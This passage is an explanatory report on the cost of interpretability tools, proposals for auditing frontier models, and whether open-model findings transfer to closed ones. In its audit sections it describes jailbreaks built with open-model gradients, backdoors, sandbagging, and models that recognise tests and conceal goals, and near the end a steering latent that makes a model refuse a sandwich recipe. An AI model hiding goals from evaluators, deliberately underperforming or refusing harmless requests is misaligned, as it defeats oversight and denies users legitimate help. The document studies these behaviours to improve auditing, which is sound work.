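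Circuit tracing with cross-layer transcoders would be harder still. A cross-layer transcoder for 61 layers needs 1,891 decoder blocks, one for each pair of layers, including each layer paired with itself. With a million latents per layer, the decoder alone would have about 14 trillion parameters. McDougall and colleagues used sparse computation software so that compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. They still had to split the decoder weights across many chips, even though their largest cross-layer transcoders were for a 1B model.

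### The price of labels

The 61 SAEs in the estimate have about 64 million latents in total, and labelling these can cost more than training the SAEs. In 2024 Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million latents with Llama 3.1 70B at $200. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the labelling pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

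Labelling with a newer and more capable model costs much more. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) estimates $0.0235 per latent with GPT-5.2, more than 100 times the price with Llama. That pipeline also uses longer prompts, of about 4,000 tokens. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports about $0.0002 per description with GPT-4o-mini and about $0.003 with GPT-4o.

Other researchers spend more on each label to try to improve it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a language model proposes a label, writes test cases, checks them against the SAE and revises the label four times. This takes 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per latent, and costs 34 times as much as a single prompt. Each latent costs $0.006 with GPT-4o-mini and less than $0.13 with frontier models.

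| Method | Price per label | 64 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt to Llama 3.1 70B (Paulo and colleagues) | $0.0002 | $13,000 |
| One prompt to GPT-4o (*Semantic Regexes*) | About $0.003 | $190,000 |
| Repeated revision with GPT-4o-mini (*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*) | $0.006 | $380,000 |
| GPT-5.2 (*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*) | $0.0235 | $1.5 million |
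| Repeated revision with a frontier model (*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*) | Up to $0.13 | Up to $8.3 million |

The cheapest labelling option may be good enough. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to labels written by a person. But they tested latents from small models, and a frontier model may have latents for concepts that are hard for Llama to recognise.

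Testing the labels costs more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues priced fuzzing with Llama 3.1 70B, using 100 passages per latent, at $676 per 100,000 latents, about 34 times the price of the labels. Fuzzing 64 million latents at that rate would cost about $430,000. The most expensive method they list, token-by-token simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would cost about $140 million. A test that compares text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) costs $50 per 100,000 latents, but its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.32, less than half that of fuzzing.

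Researchers can avoid most of this expense if they want to explain only a few behaviours. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* reports that a prompt activates latents about 4,200 times on average in a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B. Labelling all of these with GPT-5.2 would cost about $98. The paper's method first calculates which activations affect the output most, then labels at most 100 of them, for $2.35. This does not help someone who wants to search the whole dictionary for a concept such as deception, because a keyword search finds only latents that have labels.

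### Labelling neurons instead

Some researchers avoid the cost of training a dictionary by labelling the model's own neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers ran the model on a million chats and 10 billion tokens of web text, and collected the passages on which each neuron had its highest and lowest values. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini then wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron in each direction, positive and negative. A second fine-tuned model used each candidate to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the researchers kept the candidate that gave the best predictions.

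The calls to GPT-4o-mini cost $15,951. The scoring took 2,891 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs and cost $5,174, or about $1.79 an hour. The total is about $0.046 per neuron, excluding the cost of running the model to collect the passages. This is far above EleutherAI's $0.0002 per latent, partly because it includes producing 25 candidates for each direction and testing each one.

Choi and colleagues also had an expert describe 100 neurons by hand, which took six hours. The automatic descriptions predicted activations slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.55 for the expert's. That comparison favours the automatic descriptions, because the scoring model had learned from similar ones. With a scoring model that had not learned from them, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34. At the expert's pace, describing every neuron in the model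 would take about 27,500 hours.

The descriptions are based mostly on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, so they may miss what it does when less active. Choi and colleagues also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggest superposition as a possible cause.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that circuits made from the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were about as small as those made from the latents of Llama Scope. They gave the model incomplete sentences such as "The parents", which needs "are" instead of "is", and ranked the neurons by their effect on the choice of verb. They then set all but the top-ranked neurons to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons was enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. If neurons were as polysemantic as researchers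 once thought, the circuits should have been large and confusing.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers measured the MLP's output, where the contributions of different neurons are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also calculated each neuron's effect more accurately. The main benchmark consists of simple sentences built from templates, so it is weak evidence about behaviours such as deception, but they also traced a multi-step question that required the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

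In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *thezvi* (2026). From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative direction) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and plans to publish the details in a companion paper.

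Cammarata now thinks researchers, including himself, were wrong to treat superposition as the main cause of polysemantic neurons. In his view, a neuron usually starts with one concept and extends to related ones during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another was active mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses, and when he decoded them he found "pr" words.

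Some OpenAI employees called the result a historic breakthrough, but several interpretability researchers were much less impressed. Mowshowitz considers it important but overstated. He objects in particular to the idea that the share of interpretable neurons has jumped from an earlier 1.7% to 90%, because the two numbers measure different things. The 90% also can't be compared with the 4% to 10% of SAE labels that passed Ognev and colleagues' test, which applied a different standard to different units in much smaller models.

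Cammarata's standard is also lenient. He counts a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with grouped meanings, and people who look for a common thread in a set of examples can often find one. A stronger test would check whether his descriptions predict the neurons' activity on new text, as Choi and colleagues did for theirs. Outsiders can run this test because the weights of Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3 are public.

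Labelling neurons would still be expensive, even if Cammarata is right. In a trillion-parameter model like the one in the estimate, each MLP neuron has about 3 × 7,168 weights. If nearly all the parameters are in MLPs, the model has about 46 million neurons. Describing all of them at Transluce's price would cost about $2.1 million. A group would save the $93,000 for training SAEs but would have almost as many labels to write.

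### What each kind of group can afford

A university group can afford a dictionary for one layer of a trillion-parameter open-weight model. The computing costs a few thousand dollars, and a million labels cost about $200 with Llama 3.1 70B or $25,000 with GPT-5.2. Finding the money may be easier than getting 16 large GPUs at once and people who can run a model across them. A dictionary for one layer is enough to look for latents related to a particular behaviour and test them, but not to trace how the model arrives at an answer.

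A well-funded non-profit could cover every layer. Training would cost about $93,000, the cheapest labels $13,000 and fuzzing $430,000, a total of just over half a million dollars before salaries and storage. That is a large project for the field, given that Transluce's neuron descriptions cost about $21,000. Non-profits may also depend on donors for money and hardware. Paulo and colleagues had funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and used GPUs provided by CoreWeave, a cloud company.

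A large developer can afford to train a full suite of dictionaries, covering several sites, widths and levels of sparsity, and to repeat the work for each new model. At the storage price assumed above, renting space for Gemma Scope 2's 110 petabytes would cost $2.2 million a month. Smaller companies can train dictionaries on just a few layers of a large model, as Goodfire did when it released an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B.

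Outsiders can study open-weight models, though money limits how much of a model they can cover. For closed models, the main obstacle is permission. A non-profit with half a million dollars could pay for a dictionary of Claude if Claude were about the size of the model in the estimate, but it cannot record Claude's activations. The cost to the developer would not be a strong reason to refuse permission, since running a model of that size on 8 billion tokens takes only about 360 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,100.

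## Four views on who should examine frontier models

Recording a closed model's activations would take few of its developer's resources, so the dispute over access is mostly about who ought to have it. Some people would leave the examination to developers, who can study their own models and publish what they find. Others think outsiders can do most of the science on open-weight models. Advocates of rigorous audits want independent assessors to examine the internals of the closed models people actually use. A fourth group argues that permission to use a model for a particular purpose should depend on tests of that use, with knowledge of the internals as only one kind of evidence.

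### Developers should study their own models and publish

Most interpretability work on closed models happens this way today. Nobody seems to have argued in print that this arrangement is sufficient, so the case for it here is reconstructed from what developers do and what their critics concede.

A developer already has everything that dictionary work requires, including the money for computing and storage. Its researchers can start without negotiating a contract, and they can compare versions of the model saved at different points in training. They also know how the company built the model. Casper and colleagues point out that training data helps people trace a problem to its source, and that finding the right fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months of testing. An outsider would have to ask for this information or work it out again.

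The other half of the case is security. A model's weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues for outside evaluation, but lists model theft and manipulation among the risks of doing it remotely and regards nation states as a significant threat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft. Every outsider with access is another possible source of a leak, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry secrets from one to another.

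Publishing methods such as Anthropic's circuit tracing partly makes up for the secrecy, since outsiders can try them on open models. Developers also have their own reasons to examine their models. In an essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and that people outside the field are right to be concerned.

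Google has argued more directly against giving outsiders access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its AI Act, the company claimed there would always be better ways than direct access to source code to verify a system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is about source code and performance, so it doesn't establish that a developer's own interpretability research is enough.

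Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have good reason to keep many details confidential, but they don't think companies should check their own work. A company that wants to release a model quickly also decides whether the model is safe, and its safety team may come under pressure to narrow the checks or sign off early. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of what can happen when a regulator lets a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. They also report that British and American government institutes found problems in models before release and that the developers then fixed them.

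The government tests are good evidence that outsiders can catch things a developer misses. They are weaker evidence that outsiders would catch more by studying activations, because very few evaluators have had access to them.

### Open models are enough for most of the science

Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia save outside researchers much of the work of dictionary learning. Both projects depend only on the claim that open models are enough for most of the science and for checking methods in public, even if they can't answer every question about closed models.

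One reason to believe this is that methods carry over between models even though dictionaries do not. Anthropic, for example, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet with the same basic technique that others use on open models. Researchers can look for general faults in the technique on an open model, as Paulo and Belrose did when they compared SAEs trained on Llama.

Researchers don't need a developer's permission to study a model they can download. Once they have downloaded it, the developer can't withdraw access, choose their questions or delay their results, and a sceptic can repeat the experiment on the same weights. According to Casper and colleagues, most academic work on evaluating AI has historically used models with open parameters, data and methods.

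Open models have also become more capable. Researchers who can pay for the computing can now study Kimi K3, which is both open and highly capable. Even so, *Interpretability the Missing Link in Enterprise AI* describes a common perception that interpretability tools work mainly on open or smaller models.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people who want deeper access to closed models. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from open models. Researchers used an open model's gradients to construct text that broke its safeguards, then found that the same text worked on the closed models, so the open model was a good enough substitute for that purpose.

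An attack is unusually easy to check, though, because anyone can type it into the closed model and see whether it works. A researcher who finds a latent for deception in Gemma has no similar way to find out whether Claude has one. Open models are therefore more useful for answering questions about methods than questions about a particular closed model, such as whether Claude has a hidden goal.

### Auditors need white-box access to the model in use

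Governments want audits to assess how much harm a system could do and, in some cases, to explain its decisions. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will struggle to do either.

Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. Black-box tests have therefore proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't test the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. Asking the model to explain itself is unreliable, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

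A short calculation shows how much a clean test record can establish. If a model fails on a proportion p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can conclude that the failure rate is probably below 0.03%. If the model handles 10 million requests a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

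With white-box access, auditors can search for failures more efficiently. They can use gradients to find which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of relying on trial and error. They can also change the activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger with text. If the model behaves safely even then, auditors have more reason to expect it to behave safely on inputs they haven't tried. Fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that safety training only suppressed, because further training on a few examples can bring them back.

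Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions, to explain what interpretability could add. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model treats liberal and conservative users differently. A black-box auditor can compare many pairs of answers, but the model might still behave differently on an untried prompt. A white-box auditor can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell the two groups apart. If no probe can distinguish them, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not treat them differently.

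Real cases are likely to be messier. A capable model will probably represent a user's politics if the user has just mentioned them, but a probe that detects this would not show that the model uses the information. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a better one might have succeeded. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly.

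They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets, for example, found child sexual abuse material that others had overlooked. To address concerns about theft, they propose that auditors work through a restricted interface or in a secure room at the developer's offices, under legal duties like those of financial auditors.

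Developers have little incentive to offer this access voluntarily, since an audit could damage their reputation or expose them to legal claims. Casper and colleagues also fear that black-box audits will become the accepted standard and be hard to replace. A weak audit can do harm if it persuades regulators and the public to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should disclose what access the auditors had, and that more demanding audits need deeper access. They consider white-box access necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

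The argument about what black-box tests cannot establish is convincing. But the paper surveys techniques and does not compare audits, so it tells us less about how many more problems auditors would find with access to the model's internals.

#### From one model to the whole company

Two years later, Brundage and colleagues, who include Casper, developed these ideas into a plan for auditing whole companies. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep and secure access to the company's unpublished information.

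Brundage and colleagues focus on companies because an accurate finding about one model can give a misleading picture of the rest. An audit might clear a company's best-known product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. After the audit, the company might also change a filter, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the model's tools, so the public uses something different from what the auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to confirm that the audited and deployed models match, and to keep monitoring them.

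Their plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors have to take on trust:

| Level | Access to models | Length | What auditors could report | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Outputs, chains of thought and token probabilities, with safety filters on or off | Weeks to a few months | They found no sign of a given dangerous ability | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access to key systems | Months | They repeated the company's tests and got the same results | $1 million or more |
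| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models | Several years | The company has no undisclosed major training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | The same, plus tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Continuous | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are rough. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

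Full white-box access and comprehensive interpretability research begin only at AAL-3, so in the near term they recommend less access than Casper and colleagues considered necessary in 2024 for a rigorous audit. AAL-2 does allow some use of internals, for example to investigate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The cost of training SAEs does not explain why full white-box access comes so late. By the estimate in the previous section, training them for every layer of a trillion-parameter model would cost about $93,000, less than a tenth of the price of an AAL-2 audit.

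### Permission should depend on the specific use

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, agree that a model's internals can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. They call this the open-box principle. They think it is a fallacy to make such evidence the deciding condition for using a model in areas such as health care, credit or criminal justice. They would rely instead on "calibrated verification", which includes checks on outputs, monitoring after release and a way to withdraw permission.

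Konrad and colleagues argue that permission should apply to a specific use rather than to a model as a whole, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment they cite, management consultants with AI did better work on many tasks, but on one complex task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it. *The Checking Problem* (2026) gives another example, an open-weight model that scored 0.927 across a set of business workflows but only 0.319 on reconciling statements, where it did no better than chance at deciding whether a statement reconciled. A general certificate for that model would mislead a firm that wanted it for reconciliation.

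They also point out that societies already rely on experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how her mind works. It relies on exams, supervised practice, records of her results, liability for malpractice and the power to stop her from practising. Requiring an explanation of every internal mechanism in an AI system would apply a standard that is different in kind from the one used for surgeons.

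Konrad and colleagues set six conditions for a deployment:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Domain scope | Actual use stays within the approved area |
| Independent checking | Someone other than the system can check its outputs |
| Monitoring | A plan exists to detect failures and changes after release |
| Accountability | A named person or organisation is responsible |
| Contestability | People affected can get reasons and appeal |
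| Revocation | Set triggers and procedures exist for withdrawing the system |

Each condition scores 1 if the deployment meets it and documents it well enough, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

If a hospital system meets every condition except monitoring, its average is 0.83 but its verification coverage (VC) is 0, so it doesn't get permission. A VC of 1 only makes the system eligible for consideration. An institution still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

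This is a demanding standard. *The Open-Box Fallacy* rates existing rules in five areas, including medicine, credit and criminal justice, as high, medium or low on each condition, and every area has at least one low rating. For instance, medicine is weak on monitoring. A review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration found that only 62 (9%) had documents that included a prospective study for post-release surveillance. Deployers would have to fill such gaps themselves before their systems could meet the standard.

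Other researchers also prefer evidence from outputs. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification method modelled on aviation. It uses statistical tools to calculate an upper limit on a system's failure rate without access to its internals. *Beyond Explainability* (2025) argues that regulation should centre on validation, meaning evidence that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. Shen (2022) makes the strongest claim in *Trust in AI*, arguing that black-box interaction is necessary and sufficient for trust and that interpretability is neither.

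Hidden goals are a difficult case for all four views. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider behavioural tests adequate for measuring bias or showing that a model has an ability. But a model that conceals a goal during every test will produce results that look the same as those of a model with no such goal. More such tests would not help, since the statistical limit they place on failures holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models can often recognise tests. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones, while people scored 0.92.

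Seth and Sankarapu nevertheless describe interpretability as "necessary but not yet sufficient" for verifying the most serious safety claims. They would extend existing voluntary access so that evaluators can use probes, patch activations and compare a model before and after training. The forum post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* also doubts that evaluators should rely on internals, and criticises a more optimistic view that its author once held.

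*The Open-Box Fallacy* concedes that internals are plausibly the most direct evidence of deceptive goals, but argues that they are not a sufficient test for every deployment. It cites a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between hazard detection from a model's internal representations and the model's output behaviour. This is a good reason to doubt that understanding a fault is enough to correct it. But it also supports giving auditors access, because the internals held information about hazards that did not show up in the output.

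### Which views are compatible

Most of these proposals can work together. Suppose a hospital wants a closed model to draft discharge letters, and its doctors worry that the model will invent test results. University researchers could use Gemma to develop a probe that detects invented facts, and publish the probe's error rate. The developer could then train a similar probe on its own model, and an auditor could check that this probe works on the version the hospital uses. The hospital would still need to compare letters with patient records and give someone the power to stop the system.

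Brundage and colleagues similarly describe auditing as an addition to developers' safety work and to regulation, and they want separate assessments of how systems behave in particular high-risk settings. Konrad and colleagues would use four kinds of evidence: evidence from model internals, independent review, tests of behaviour, and input from experts and affected people.

The views conflict over whether developers' own research is sufficient and whether examining a model's internals is necessary. If developers' own research is sufficient, independent audits are unnecessary, a conclusion that advocates of audits reject. Casper and colleagues consider white-box access necessary for a rigorous audit, while Konrad and colleagues think people don't need to understand a model's mechanisms wherever they can check its outputs independently. Both could be right about the discharge letters, since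 a doctor can compare each letter with the patient's record. The disagreement is harder to resolve when a model has a concealed goal, because there may be no output to check until the harm occurs.

They also differ on what needs approval. Konrad and colleagues would require permission for each particular deployment and hold the deployer responsible, so each organisation that built an open-weight model into an important process would have its own duties. Brundage and colleagues focus on the developer, because even a model that the company uses only internally can cause harm, which a hospital's checks on its letters would not detect.

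### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Four questions of fact could change how much weight each view deserves. One is how well open-weight models serve as surrogates for closed ones. If findings on Gemma or Kimi K3 usually hold for Claude and GPT, outsiders can learn much of what they need without a developer's permission. If findings often don't carry over, research on open models can still test methods, but it can't support conclusions about a particular closed model.

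It also matters whether outsiders can check developers' published claims. Running Anthropic's published code on Llama doesn't confirm what Anthropic found inside Claude. The case for leaving the work to developers would be stronger if they could release enough evidence for others to test such findings. Without that evidence, readers have to trust the developer's choice and interpretation of examples.

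The value of white-box audits depends on how much more auditors find when they can examine a model's internals. A fair test would compare two groups of auditors with the same time, skill and background information, but give only one group access to activations and weights. If the group with access found many more serious problems, the extra cost and security risk would be easier to justify. If both groups found much the same problems, the money might be better spent on testing particular uses and monitoring them after release.

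Finally, it is unclear whether access can be both secure and independent. An auditor with a copy of the weights can run any test without asking the developer, but someone could steal that copy. If the auditor works on the developer's computers instead, the weights are easier to protect, but the developer may be able to limit or watch the tests. If no arrangement can avoid both problems, regulators and developers will have to decide how much independence to give up for security.

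## Whether findings on open models hold for closed ones

Researchers who study an open-weight model in place of a closed one are using it as a surrogate. To test directly whether their results hold for the closed model, they would have to compare the internals of both, but outsiders can see only the open model's. They can still compare how the two models respond to the same changes in their input. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven models this way: four from the Qwen 2.5 family, four Llamas, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

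The researchers, who work at Meta, ran the Qwen models and the smallest Llama themselves, so they could record activations from those five models. They reached the other six through an API and treated them all as closed. But three of the six are larger Llamas with public weights, so only half of the study's "open-to-closed" pairs involve a model whose weights are secret.

### What an API reveals

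The comparison depends on APIs that return probabilities for the likeliest next tokens. A model computes these from its final activation vector, z. Each token t in the vocabulary has its own vector, uₜ, and the log of its probability is

log P(t) = z·uₜ − C

where C depends on the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary. An outsider who sees only the top few tokens can't calculate C. But if the question has a true-or-false answer, C cancels when the outsider subtracts one log-probability from the other:

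ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z·(u_true − u_false)

This number, the log-odds, is positive when the model favours "true" and negative when it favours "false". It measures how far z extends along a particular direction, so the API gives outsiders a small but exact piece of information about the model's internals. The Claude and GPT-5 families don't return log-probabilities to users, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave them out.

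To find out which parts of the input matter, the researchers deleted one segment at a time and asked again. The attribution of a segment is the log-odds with the full text minus the log-odds without that segment. Suppose the question is whether people can drive across a bridge, and the passage reads: "The bridge opened in 1932. It carries two railway tracks. Cars have been banned since 1998." Two imaginary models might give these results:

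| Text | Log-odds, model A | Attribution, model A | Log-odds, model B | Attribution, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | −2.9 | | −3.5 | |
| Without "opened in 1932" | −2.7 | −0.2 | −3.2 | −0.3 |
| Without "railway tracks" | −2.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −2.6 |
| Without "banned since 1998" | 0.7 | −3.6 | −2.5 | −1.0 |

Both models answer "false" to the full question. Model A relies mostly on the ban and changes its answer when the ban is removed, while model B relies mostly on the railway tracks.

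Chlenski and colleagues measure agreement with r², the squared correlation between two models' values. It is 1 if one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Prediction fidelity is the r² between the models' log-odds over all questions, and attribution fidelity is the r² between their attributions over all deleted segments. Attribution fidelity is about 0.003 for the three sentences about the bridge.

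### Agreement on answers and on evidence

The main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages, with 3,270 questions and 27,516 deletions. The figures below are medians over pairs of models:

| Questions included | Prediction fidelity, all pairs | Attribution fidelity, all pairs | Prediction fidelity, open-to-closed | Attribution fidelity, open-to-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
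| All | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Correct answer is false | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Correct answer is true, both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Correct answer is false, both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.49 |

The top row suggests that models often agree on the answer while disagreeing about the evidence for it. But the gap narrows when the researchers separate the questions by correct answer, and it reverses when they keep only the questions both models got right.

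This happens because prediction fidelity over all questions mostly measures whether two models give the same answers. Suppose two models both have log-odds of about 5 on true questions and −5 on false ones, with independent random variation around those values (a standard deviation of 2). Among the true questions alone, or the false ones alone, the two models' log-odds are uncorrelated. But if half the questions are true, the r² over all of them is (25/29)², or 0.74. Attributions are differences between log-odds, so most of this effect cancels out. The two kinds of fidelity therefore can't be compared directly, and the gap in the top row is only weak evidence that models reach the same answers for different reasons.

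The attribution figures are more useful on their own. An r² of 0.40 means that a typical open model's attributions account for about 40% of the variation in a closed model's. Random variation between runs explains little of the rest, since even the noisiest pair of models could have reached 0.91. Sentence position doesn't explain the agreement either. For sentences within the passages, the median over all pairs was 0.40, and it fell to 0.02 when the researchers shuffled attributions among sentences with the same position and the same answers.

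Median agreement over all pairs fell from 0.45 to 0.17 when Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences. It was 0.15 on WinoGrande, where the model chooses a word to fill a blank. The BoolQ results leave out cases in which a closed model gave one answer such a high probability that the other dropped out of the list its API returned.

Choosing a surrogate from the same family helped only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B had a median attribution fidelity of 0.45 with the three larger Llamas, compared with 0.39 for open-to-closed pairs from different families. Prediction fidelity, or how well the models' answers agree, is a better guide. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94. Outsiders can measure prediction fidelity with few resources and use it to choose among candidate surrogates.

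Some individual explanations carried over well. The researchers ranked BoolQ questions by how strongly Qwen 2.5 14B's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance and 63% from picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question. On the remaining questions, the two models agreed 47% of the time.

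This works mainly for questions that Qwen answers "true", because a passage often states a true answer in one sentence. It works poorly for the closed model's mistakes. Even in Qwen's top third, when a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time. A surrogate that doesn't make the same errors as a closed model would therefore give an auditor little help in explaining them.

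### The access-validity inversion

Chlenski and colleagues found that some measurements of a model's internals explained its answers much less well than deletions through an API, even though they require more access. They call this the access-validity inversion. Their clearest example is attention, the weights that determine how much information a model moves from one token to another. The average attention on each segment was very similar across the five models they could open, with a median r² of 0.90, but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. Similar attention patterns in Llama and GPT-4o would therefore not be good evidence that they use a passage in the same way.

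Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself, because attention weights can't be negative and so can't indicate whether a sentence pushes the model towards "true" or "false". When the researchers compared only the size of the effect, average attention explained about 20% of the variation, or 14% for sentences within the passage.

They also measured how far each deletion moved z. An attribution is the product of three things:

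Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos θ

Here Δz is the change in z, v is the direction u_true − u_false, and θ is the angle between them. The models agreed closely on the distance z moved (0.84) but not on the cosine (0.20). Much of the agreement on distance arose because deleting an instruction moves z a long way in every model, and the agreement was lower (0.60) for passage sentences alone. Even so, the distance in an open model explained 43% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions to passage sentences.

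The inversion is therefore well supported for attention but not for internal measurements in general, because the study did not test activation patching, steering vectors or SAE latents, which interpretability researchers would be more likely to use. Even perfect attribution fidelity would not show that two models share a mechanism, since they could rely on the same sentence and process it differently.

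### Whether different models learn the same latents

Researchers have compared latents directly, but only between open models. The comparison is difficult because SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable ones mostly responded to surface details, and 39% of their labels mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for the stable ones. If a researcher finds a latent in Gemma but not in Llama, the cause might be a difference between the models or between the SAEs. A fair comparison would use latents that reappear reliably within each model.

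*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cited in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), raises the same problem for dictionaries of different widths. It concludes that there may be no single correct list of latents to compare.

Training one dictionary on several models avoids the need to match latents afterwards. Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary for four small models explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. The activations of its latents were also 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as those of the best-matched latents from separate SAEs. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates several models' activations into a common space and trains one SAE there, with 32 latents active at a time. On the same text, about 24 of the 32 active latents were the same for any two models. The overlap was just as large for OLMo, which was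 added after the SAE was trained.

These results show that one list of latents can describe several models well, though the training methods encourage that outcome. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tested.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for differences between models as well as similarities. They trained a crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, reserving 5% of its latents for features found in only one of the models. They also took a steering direction that makes Llama sycophantic and rebuilt it for Qwen from the corresponding shared latents. It made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

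In the part reserved for Qwen, the researchers found a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Raising the latent made Qwen produce propaganda, and lowering it made the answer more truthful. The equivalent change in Llama had almost no effect. In a second comparison, the researchers found a latent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals over copyright. Raising it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

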